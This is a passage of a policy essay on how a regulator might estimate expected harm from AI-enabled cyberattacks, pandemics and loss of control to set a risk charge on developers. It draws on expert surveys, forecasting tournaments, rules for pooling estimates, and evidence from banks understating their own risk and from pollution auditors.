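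The simulated experts sometimes gave lower estimates of how much a model would help attackers when it could solve a harder task, although the instructions stated that it could solve all the easier tasks too. If a charge were based on these estimates, a developer could reduce its bill by making its model better at hacking. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, because the estimator is the same kind of system as the one it assesses. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the estimator and the model whose Cybench score set the October 2025 level.

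The estimating method explains at least part of the fall in the two scenarios where AI seemed to help the victims. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would slow down skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removes the rare, very large losses that raise an average. In the blackout example, narrowing the damage range from $5–75 billion to $5–15 billion cuts the average from $20 billion to $10 billion, even though the best guess stays the same.

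SaferAI's researchers think the results can help defenders choose priorities, but they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. That would include a government's decision about how large a charge to set. Newer models are more capable than the AI of October 2025, so even a perfect estimate for that level would be out of date.

### An experiment with real people

Experiments can replace some of the experts' guesses. The UK government's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). In the trial, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with help from AI models that included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

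The challenges included three chains of tasks, each a complete attack. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical skills. The effects on completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but that difference was not significant either.

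RAND's result sounds less alarming than SaferAI's, but the two studies measured different things. SaferAI assumed that attackers could use AI without restrictions, whereas in RAND's trial the models refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI. None of the participants were expert hackers, and a trial cannot show how many new gangs AI would attract.

The trial was also too small to measure rare successes. If 80 people with AI all failed at a hard attack, the true success rate could still be up to about 3.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the blackout example, raising an attempt's chance of success from 1.5% to 3.7% would increase the expected harm from $1.2 billion a year to almost $3 billion. A trial that finds no effect therefore doesn't rule out a risk high enough to justify a large charge.

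A trial is better evidence than a panel's opinion for the stages it covers, so a regulator could use the results to correct the experts' figures. Jackson and colleagues recommend checking parts of a risk model against trials. Researchers would have to repeat the trials as models improved, and this one took about five months to run.

### Asking experts for the total

A simpler procedure would be to show experts the AI model and ask how much damage it is likely to do in a year. They could account for factors that SaferAI's multiplication leaves out. For example, more groups will take up an attack if it becomes more profitable, but SaferAI estimates the number of attackers separately from their chance of success. If the higher success rate in the blackout example attracted ten groups instead of five, the expected harm with AI would be $2.4 billion rather than $1.2 billion. Experts might also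 know much more about a model than its scores on two benchmarks. And if they agreed about every stage but disagreed about the total, the formula would not show their disagreement.

Experts can answer narrow questions more easily, and a broad question lets each of them imagine a different attack. But SaferAI's researchers accept that dividing a scenario too finely can omit routes an expert would have accounted for by instinct. They have not yet compared narrow and broad questions on the same risk.

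The longer procedure, estimating each factor separately, works better for a charge because developers will dispute their bills. A developer can challenge the number of attackers or the chance of getting into a network, and a court can examine the evidence for each. Nine people's opinion that the damage will be $1 billion is much harder to challenge. The regulator could still ask for a direct estimate of the total as a check, and look for a missing factor if the two answers were far apart.

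### Bayesian networks and dark speculation

SaferAI represents each scenario as a simple Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows showing which factors depend on which. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses such networks to estimate the probability that risk has crossed a set threshold, with phishing as its case study. It models the wider system of attackers, AI capabilities and defences instead of following one attack from start to finish. The resulting estimate could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

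These networks can update an estimate when new evidence arrives. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can write working malware. The regulator runs a test that 90% of models with this ability pass and 10% of other models pass. If the model passes, the probability rises to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 69%. The regulator could then revise the charge without consulting all the experts again.

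The networks become unwieldy as they grow. If a yes-or-no factor has ten yes-or-no causes, somebody has to supply a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. The standard kind also can't represent a loop, such as attacks leading to better defences, which then reduce attacks. The chance of crossing a threshold doesn't show how much harm a model could do. Two models might each have a 30% chance of crossing it, though one could do $2 billion of damage and the other $200 billion. This approach is therefore better suited to deciding whether a model needs an audit than to calculating a charge.

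Neither approach can assign a probability to a disaster that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify more possible disasters. One team would write detailed accounts of imaginary AI catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each one. The teams would repeat this process regularly.

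Carpenter and colleagues take the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program as their precedent. One exercise in 2024 described a car bomb containing radioactive caesium-137 going off at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind from the south-west. Insurers had to assume the attack happened and estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical claims. Carpenter and colleagues also want an estimate of how likely such an event is, which is harder to produce. They use a mathematical model to argue that their process gives more complete and better-calibrated estimates than relying on past events alone, though this depends on the model's assumptions and is not a test on real forecasts.

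Under a charge, each scenario added to the list would cost developers money. If the existing scenarios came to $600 million a year and a new one added $150 million, the bill would rise by a quarter with no change to the model. Developers would have a reason to fight each addition, even when the earlier total was too low. It probably would be, because participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought many current methods might give only a lower bound on the risk.

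### Biological weapons and loss of control

SaferAI has tested its method in depth only on cyberattacks, which are also the subject of the Bayesian-network paper. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues treats these as the two leading proposals, but neither has yet produced a comparable model for biological weapons or loss of control. SaferAI's researchers believe their method would work for both risks, but neither risk has an equivalent of ATT&CK, so modellers would first have to agree on the stages.

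Researchers have begun to estimate the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism. In 2025, Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI published estimates of how test results could translate into that risk. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, researchers doing this kind of work start from a hypothetical finding, such as that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science students who could make a virus as complex as influenza. They then estimate how much this would increase the chance of a lone terrorist causing an epidemic. A regulator would still need to find out whether a particular model had that effect on students.

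The historical record also limits the baseline for biological attacks, but only loosely. If there had been no attack of a certain size for 50 years, the yearly rate could still be as high as 6% at 95% confidence.

Loss of control has no history of attacks to count and no human attackers to survey. A modeller could use the number of copies of a model and how long they run in place of attackers and attempts, but a hidden flaw would affect all the copies at once. SaferAI is taking a more qualitative approach to this risk. A government that introduced a charge on catastrophic risk now would have worked-out models mainly for cybercrime, and would have to rely much more on experts' direct judgement for engineered pandemics and loss of control.

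## Which figure to charge on when estimates differ by orders of magnitude

A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to the next. In 2017 two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, scrambled the data on hundreds of thousands of computers. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2026) puts the damage at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Its estimates of the additional damage to expect if AI made worms easier to build range from about $1 billion to $52 billion a year, depending on how the question is asked.

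### GovAI's estimates for worms

Both 2017 worms used attack code stolen from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti call code of this quality an elite exploit, meaning that it takes over widely used software, gains high privileges on the machine and needs no click from the victim. They compared a baseline in which AI improves no further with an uplift scenario in which a trial finds that the best AI lets 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers write an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. In the uplift scenario, anyone can also download the model without safeguards.

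The researchers ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Of the 33 people they invited, 21 replied in July and August 2025. Eight were cybersecurity experts and 13 were superforecasters, people who have scored highly in forecasting tournaments. A second wave, in December and January, drew 17 replies, only four of them from experts. The experts were people the researchers could easily reach, and some had already commented on drafts of the study. Respondents earned about $700 on average, but nobody will score most of their forecasts, because the trial they depend on is hypothetical.

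Halstead and Righetti first used a risk model with five classes of attacker, from lone hobbyists to state teams of 1,000. For each class they multiplied the chance that it could launch a worm by the chance that at least one member would be willing to. If the results are p1 to p5, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)(1 − p4)(1 − p5).

With only two classes, at 20% and 10%, the combined probability would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. Multiplying that by $10 billion in damage would give an expected harm of $2.8 billion. The researchers supplied the damage figures themselves, from $1 billion to $150 billion. In this model, the uplift adds roughly $1–10 billion a year.

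They also asked respondents directly for the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. With uplift, the median expert's answer rose 3.5-fold to 41%, and the median superforecaster's tripled to 15%. They then asked for the probabilities of various totals of damage from all worms in 2026 and calculated the expected total from the answers. In the table, the charge base is the harm with uplift minus the baseline. The uplift figures for large worms assume that damage per worm stays the same, so expected harm rises in proportion to the chance of an attack.

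| Question | Baseline, per year | With uplift | Charge base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model, first major worm | – | – | $1–10 billion |
| First worm over $10 billion, median expert | $2.4 billion | $8.4 billion | $6 billion |
| First worm over $10 billion, median superforecaster | $1 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| All worms, median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion | $52 billion |
| All worms, median superforecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion | $23 billion |

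The same experts' answers thus support a charge base of either $6 billion or $52 billion. Part of the gap arises because the risk model counts only the first major worm, since that attack might prompt better defences or inspire copycats. But if attacks are independent, a 41% chance of at least one attack a year corresponds to an average of 0.53 attacks, so counting later worms raises the figure by only 29%.

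The size of the worst worm matters more. The risk model stops at $150 billion in damage, but the median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance, even without uplift, of total damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That chance alone amounts to $1–10 billion a year in expected damage.

Halstead and Righetti do not believe the survey's baseline answers about all worms. Since 2009, two data-damaging worms have cost at least $1 billion, a rate of about 13% a year, and the average damage was around $1 billion a year. The survey's baselines are ten times higher. They argue that small worms can't make up the difference, because worms spread exponentially and a few huge attacks should account for most of the harm. They therefore give more weight to the other methods.

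That is a fair reason to doubt the figures, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Two attacks in 16 years are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a long-run rate anywhere from one in 66 years to nearly one every two years. And if a trillion-dollar worm had a 0.1% chance of occurring each year, we would expect to see none in 16 years. Setting a charge on catastrophic risk requires an estimate of these rare, huge losses, for which the record provides the least evidence.

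Estimates can also have similar totals but differ widely on the causes. The researchers estimated a 4% chance that at least one team of ten experienced hackers would release a worm if it could, while the median expert estimated 60% and the median superforecaster 90%. For state teams of 100, the figures were 4%, 57% and 18%. The totals were still within about a factor of ten of one another.

A regulator would have to adjust these figures before charging for a particular model. They assume that AI can provide the uplift and that the model has no safeguards, though respondents expected safeguards to lower the risk. The regulator would have to multiply by the chance that the model provides this much help, then divide the harm among all the models that do. In the survey, the median expert expected uplift in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti think both dates now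 look too late, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model of 2026 was far better at writing exploits than its predecessors. If a regulator gave a 30% chance that an unprotected model of this kind provides the uplift, the experts' answers would imply $1.8 billion or $15.6 billion.

### Wider disagreement about larger disasters

Individual estimates differ much more for disasters that would kill a large part of humanity than for worms, which have at least struck before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds for prize money. Few were persuaded. According to FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of the world's people,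 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

The median AI expert estimated a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI, and the median superforecaster estimated 0.38%. Estimates varied more among the AI experts than between the two medians. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. If the charge were proportional to the estimate, a developer who owed $1 billion at 0.25% would owe $48 billion at 12%.

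The form of the question can matter even more. Estimates of extinction risk from members of the public fell about a millionfold when FRI asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, instead of asking for percentages. A drop that large would reduce a $1 billion charge to $1,000. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller for experts, who had already formed views, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. A critic replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the estimate a thousandfold. Neither had evidence from a test on experts. Until someone runs one, a regulator should at least publish its question and keep the same format every year. Otherwise, it could lower everyone's charges by rewording the survey.

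More discussion may not bring the two sides together. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people concerned about AI and sceptics, whose forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart. According to its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, neither side moved much. Learning the answer to one of the short-term questions most likely to settle the dispute would narrow the gap by only about one point.

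In its more recent survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), FRI asked experts in May and June 2026 about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans by 2030 (the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). By 2100 the figures are 2% and 10%. A regulator that thought rapid progress had a 20% chance would estimate the risk by 2050 at 1.8%, and one that thought it had an 80% chance would estimate it at 4.2%. The charge base would more than double between these two views of AI progress, even if both regulators accepted the experts' conditional figures.

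The same survey asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. In 2022 the superforecasters were less worried than the experts, so a regulator can't assume that using superforecasters' estimates will always produce a lower charge.

Different surveys are hard to combine because they define the harm differently. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that an event of that kind comes by 2031 if it happens at all, which implies about a 16% chance that it happens by then. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm over five years in each of 18 areas of AI risk, and gives more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as examples of such harm. If the 18 areas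 were independent, the chance of catastrophic harm in at least one would be at least 85%. But they overlap, and they include slow harms such as unemployment that no single event causes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* and the report it announced presented some answers as the probability of rapid progress, although the question had asked what share of panellists would eventually choose that description. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected both documents after critics pointed out the mistake.

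### Six ways to pool five estimates

A regulator has to turn a panel's answers into one figure. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance that the invented model causes its $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50.

| Pooling rule | Yearly chance | Charge base |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 8,700 | $115 million |
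| Pooled odds | 1 in 8,700 | $115 million |
| 75th percentile | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion |
| Mean weighted by past accuracy | 1 in 850 | $1.2 billion |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 in 240 | $4.2 billion |

The median does not depend on how extreme the other answers are, so no single panellist can move the charge very far. If the most worried expert changed 1 in 50 to 1 in 2, the charge would stay at $100 million. But the median is sensitive to who sits on the panel. Adding two more experts who say 1 in 1,000,000 would move it to 1 in 100,000 and cut the charge to $10 million, while the arithmetic mean would fall by less than a third.

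The geometric mean multiplies the five probabilities and takes the fifth root, so a tenfold change in any one of them changes the result by the same factor, whether that probability is high or low. One very low answer can therefore greatly reduce the charge. If the least worried expert said 1 in a billion instead of 1 in a million, the charge would drop from $115 million to $29 million, and a single answer of zero would reduce it to zero. Under the arithmetic mean, the change from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion would lower the charge by about $200,000.

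Pooling odds means taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For middling probabilities, this works better than taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. Two experts who say 10% and 90% have odds of 1/9 and 9, whose geometric mean is 1, or a 50% chance, while the geometric mean of the probabilities is 30%. For small probabilities, the odds and the probability are almost equal, so both methods give almost the same figure, and a single estimate of zero still makes the charge zero.

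Charging on an upper percentile is meant to be cautious, like the margin insurers add for uncertainty. It would also reward a developer for funding research that brings the higher estimates down. But when one estimate is far above the rest, a charge based on an upper percentile can still fall well below the expected harm. In the example, the 75th percentile is less than a quarter of the arithmetic mean.

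If the regulator thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean is the correct probability. One fifth of 1 in 50, plus one fifth of 1 in 1,000, and so on, comes to 1 in 240. But the most worried expert supplies 95% of the total. If that expert raised the estimate to 1 in 10, the charge would go from $4.2 billion to $20 billion.

Weighting the experts by past accuracy would be a natural way to limit this. The table gives them weights of 30%, 30%, 20%, 15% and 5%, from the least to the most worried, as if the less worried had done better on earlier questions. Reversing the weights, as if the more worried had done better, would make the charge $6.3 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had resolved, and found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on them and their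 estimates of long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but on four AI benchmarks the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. A regulator could therefore raise or lower the charge by choosing which questions to count. The weights could also be based on how well participants predicted one another's answers, and the people who were best at that gave lower estimates of risk.

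In the same check, the median of the group's forecasts beat the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. This is good evidence for using medians to forecast benchmark scores or the price of hydrogen, where errors in opposite directions cancel out, but weaker evidence for basing a charge on the median. Expected harm depends on rare disasters, and a median can be accurate about ordinary events while leaving out the possibility that the worried minority is right.

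The best starting point for a charge is the arithmetic mean of the estimates, with weights that the regulator states openly. In the example, nearly all of the charge depends on whether the expert who said 1 in 50 deserves a weight of 20%, 5% or zero, so the regulator should concentrate on examining that expert's reasons. Using the median, or any other rule that skips this judgement, in effect gives the expert zero weight.

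### The cost of a charge that is too high or too low

Suppose the invented model brings its developer $500 million a year, with no other benefits, and the regulator believes its yearly risk is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The expected harm is then either $100 million or $10 billion a year. If the regulator charges $100 million, the model stays on the market, and society loses $9.5 billion a year on balance if the risk is 1 in 100. If the regulator charges $10 billion, the developer withdraws the model, and society gives up $400 million a year if the risk is 1 in 10,000. The higher charge is better if the chance of the higher risk is above about 4%.

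That result holds only if the model is worth fairly little. A model worth $50 billion a year would stay on the market at either charge, and should. But if the regulator adopted an estimate of 1 in 10, the $100 billion charge would force the model off the market, and society would lose almost $50 billion a year if the true risk was 1 in 10,000. A lower charge may have the same effect if most of the benefit goes to users, because the developer compares the charge only with its own income.

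Overcharging can cause losses by leading developers to spend too much on safeguards. A developer charged $10 billion will pay up to $5 billion for a safeguard that halves its risk and therefore its charge. If the true expected harm is $100 million, the safeguard is worth only $50 million. If the charge is instead $100 million and the true expected harm is $10 billion, the developer will pay no more than $50 million for a safeguard worth $5 billion. The largest possible loss is $4.95 billion in either case.

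The better argument for leaning towards the higher estimates is that the government can cut an excessive charge the next year, but it can't reverse a pandemic that a higher charge might have prevented. A model withdrawn because of the excessive charge can return after the cut, although some users and investors may not.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue that governments should not rely on such estimates at all. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is about human extinction, but if its reasoning is right, most of it would also apply to a charge on lesser catastrophes.

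They argue that a state that imposes burdens on people must, to be legitimate, give them an explanation that reasonable people can't simply reject. A number alone doesn't meet that requirement. They know of three ways to justify a probability. An insurer uses past cases, such as the accidents of similar drivers. An astronomer can use theory, extending the known relationship between the size and frequency of asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones to large ones that nobody has seen. A forecaster can also rely on personal judgement and point to a good record.

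They argue that extinction by AI has no similar past cases. People have compared it to animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these reveal little about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. There is also no theory for calculating the risk, as there is for asteroid impacts, so estimates rest on judgement. On the quality of that judgement, they point to the spread of answers in the 2022 tournament, where the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation.

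These premises are weaker for the disasters that a charge would probably cover first. There are past cases of worms, though only two large ones. Researchers can also model an attack as a series of steps and test some of them in trials. They still have to rely on judgement for the other steps, such as whether a terrorist group would want to release a worm, and GovAI's answers on willingness ranged from 4% to 90%. The argument is therefore stronger against a charge for loss of control than against one for cyberattacks.

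Narayanan and Kapoor's most original point is that a good forecasting record can't show who is right about rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling the two apart with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another. If a charge were based on the cautious forecaster's figure, a model with a 1-in-a-million risk would be charged $10 billion instead of $1 million, and nobody could prove the mistake.

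FRI's check gives no reason to think they are wrong about this. It also means that a forecaster who is too optimistic about rare disasters could go undetected until one happened, so the point alone doesn't show that a charge would be too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the errors lean upwards. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and some scoring rules set an unlimited penalty for giving an event zero probability if it then occurs, which encourages high guesses. Pooling estimates can't remove a bias that all the forecasters share. The selection effect is plausible, since about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The scoring effect can't explain GovAI's figures, because respondents were paid for their time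 rather than for accuracy. There is also evidence of error in the other direction. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

Defenders of a charge can also reply that a government that declines to use any estimate is still setting a charge of zero, which is harder to justify than most of the estimates. This reply works only against someone who wants no policy. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government can require testing or security without knowing whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, but needs that number to set a charge. That is a disadvantage of charging, and the larger the charge, the more it resembles the restrictions on open models that they give as an example of a costly policy.

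A more modest defence is that a charge needs only to rank the models correctly. If the riskier model always pays more, developers have a reason to be safer, even if every figure is ten times too high. Three invented models, each capable of a $1 trillion disaster, show how far this goes:

| Model | True yearly risk | Correct charge | Every estimate ten times too high | Ranks only, same revenue as the correct charges |
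|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $10 billion | $555 million |
| Y | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $1 billion | $370 million |
| Z | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $100 million | $185 million |

In the last column, the regulator knows only how the models rank by risk, and charges them in the ratio 3:2:1. The safest model pays more than 18 times too much, and the riskiest pays about half of what it should. X's developer could cut X's risk by four-fifths and still pay $555 million, because X would still be the riskiest. A ranking therefore isn't enough to set charges. If the regulator knew the right ratios (100:10:1) and the right total revenue, it could set the correct charges even if its risk estimates were all ten times too high. But it can't know the right total without knowing how large the risk is.

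Ratios seem easier to agree on than levels. GovAI's experts estimated that uplift would multiply the chance of a large worm by 3.5, and its superforecasters estimated 3, although the experts' probabilities were more than twice as high. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. This would happen if each person tended to guess high or low, and a ratio cancels out that tendency. Jackson and colleagues report that their workshop participants were encouraged by the high correlation between simulated and human experts' estimates, but estimates can be highly correlated even when one group's are ten times lower.

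But none of these surveys asked people to compare two actual models, and the simulated experts in SaferAI's cyber study sometimes rated a more capable model as less dangerous. Ratios are also harder to estimate when there are several kinds of harm. If model X helps hackers more and model Y helps makers of biological weapons more, their order depends on how the level of cyber risk compares with the level of biological risk.

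Where the ratios are accurate, a government can use them with a cap. The American sulphur programme set its cap as a fraction of past emissions. A cap at half of this year's estimated AI risk would halve the true risk even if every estimate was ten times too high, because the same error would affect the cap and the permits. Regulators would still not know whether half was safe enough. The cap would also fail if the error changed over time, for example if new models all reached the top score on the tests and so looked no more dangerous than last year's.

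## Who makes the estimate, and what happens when the payer does

Every stage of a risk estimate involves judgement, so whoever makes the estimate can change the charge without lying. In GovAI's survey on computer worms, the same experts' answers supported a charge base of either $6 billion or $52 billion, depending on the question, and a developer could defend the lower figure in good faith.

Five parties could make the estimate. They differ in what they know, who pays them and what they lose if it is too low.

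| Estimator | What it knows | Who pays it | What it loses if the figure is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The most, including unreleased models and internal incidents | Itself | Nothing, unless a disaster happens |
| Regulator | What developers must show it | Taxpayers | Public trust, after a disaster |
| Licensed private verifier | What its contract lets it see | Usually the developer | Its licence, if the regulator notices |
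| Insurer | What it demands before it offers cover | The developer, through premiums | Its own money, up to the policy limit |
| Expert panel | Public evidence and briefings | Usually the regulator | Some reputation |

The developer has the best information and the strongest motive to understate the risk. A regulator doesn't have that motive, but it depends on what developers show it and competes with them for specialists. Its staff may also prefer high estimates, because the public will blame them for a disaster but hardly notice a useful model that the charge kept off the market. Panel members have little at stake whether the estimate is high or low.

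### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks provide the best evidence of what happens when the payer makes the estimate. A bank lends mostly borrowed money, such as deposits, but regulators require it to fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less of it.

The Basel rules are international standards for how much capital banks need. Basel II, which Germany adopted in 2007, let a bank with supervisor-approved models use its own estimate of the chance that each borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate reduced the capital the bank needed, just as a lower declared risk would reduce a charge based on AI risk.

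Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used German loan records to test whether banks' estimates of default risk changed once they affected capital requirements. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so a firm could have a loan from one bank under the new rules and another from a bank still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the firm's chance of default, but only the first bank's estimate affected its capital requirement.

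For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower. On a €10 million loan to a typical borrower, the bank would need €519,000 of capital instead of €585,000–609,000. The gap was much wider when the researchers compared estimates with the defaults that followed. They split about 238,000 loans under the new rules into four equal groups:

| Bank's estimate of the yearly chance of default | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, on the bank's estimate | The same, on the actual default rate |
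|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

At the actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, or 76% more.

The smallest estimates were the least accurate, which is worrying for a charge on events with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. Part of the reason is the Basel formula, under which a small cut in a low probability saves much more capital than the same cut in a high one. A charge proportional to risk would not have that feature. But Behn and colleagues also quote Jens Weidmann, then head of Germany's central bank, on how hard it is to assess the default probability of loans that rarely default. For AI catastrophes, there are no past cases to count.

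The banks seem to have known that their estimates were low, because they charged more interest on loans under the new rules, even to the same firm in the same year. But low estimates could also arise without anyone intending them. A bank whose model is too optimistic about a firm will offer it better terms and win its business, so the loans that banks make will tend to carry optimistic estimates. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened but think the interest rates suggest the banks knew.

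Supervisors had little chance of noticing the understatement. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors checked them one at a time without seeing the interest rates. A fall in the estimates for existing loans when the rules changed would have attracted attention, but there was none, and the understatement came mainly with new loans. Behn and colleagues doubt that models run by the supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would have adapted their lending to whatever formula the supervisors chose.

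Banks also report how much they might lose on trading, usually as the daily loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate bank should exceed its figure 0.63 times a quarter on average. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) counted these breaches in 497 quarterly observations of large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. The average was close to that, at 0.54. But banks understated risk most when they could least afford to hold more capital. When a bank's capital had fallen by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter.

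One objection is that the financial crisis both used up banks' capital and made their models fail. Breaches rose from 0.09 a quarter in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009. Begley and colleagues answered this by looking at the penalties. A bank faces more scrutiny and usually a higher capital requirement once it has five breaches in a year. A bank with four therefore has more to lose from another breach than a bank with five, although its model is probably about as good. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. This is good evidence of a motive, but counting breaches doesn't show how much too low the reported figures were.

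*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares the default probabilities that American banks estimated for the same borrowers on loans they had made jointly. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. The difference between low-capital and high-capital banks was as much as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan, and therefore the capital it requires, by about a third. The relationship also held for the same bank as its capital changed, which makes it less likely that low-capital banks are simply less cautious in general. It was stronger for loans to private companies, where outsiders have less information to check an estimate against.

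Firestone and Rezende (2013) found that only a few of nine large American banks set default probabilities consistently above or below the median bank's. The banks' estimates of how much they would lose after a default differed more. For identical loans, the bank with the highest loss estimates would need twice as much capital as the bank with the lowest. The results suggest that biased default probabilities were not universal, but comparing banks can't reveal an understatement they all share.

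International regulators responded by raising the minimum default probability a bank may use and by limiting how far its own models can reduce its capital below the standard requirement. A risk charge could have a similar limit. Suppose a standard formula gives a charge of $100 million and the law lets a developer's own estimate reduce it by no more than 30%. A developer that declares $10 million of expected harm would then pay $70 million. The limit restricts what a developer can gain by understating expected harm, but it overcharges one whose model really is that safe.

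An AI developer would have more room to understate its risk than these banks had. Their estimates were too low even though they could be checked against thousands of defaults every year. Self-assessment may also favour the largest firms. Only 45 of the biggest German banks adopted the model-based rules, which were expensive to follow, and they increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. A large AI company could similarly afford risk modellers to find defensible reasons for a low estimate, while a smaller rival paid a standard charge.

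### Changing who hires the auditor

Outside auditors are the usual remedy for self-reporting, but they may not help if the firm they audit chooses and pays them. The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit yearly pollution audits since 1996, and each plant hired its own auditor. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200–300, less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors presumably skipped readings.

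Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put a random half under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
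- After a random 20% of visits, an independent technical agency returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported more accurately under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

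Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cuts at the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. Another part of the experiment added government inspectors, which roughly doubled inspections from two to four per plant each year. The inspectors found more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly, according to a preliminary analysis in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Duflo and her colleagues explain that an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

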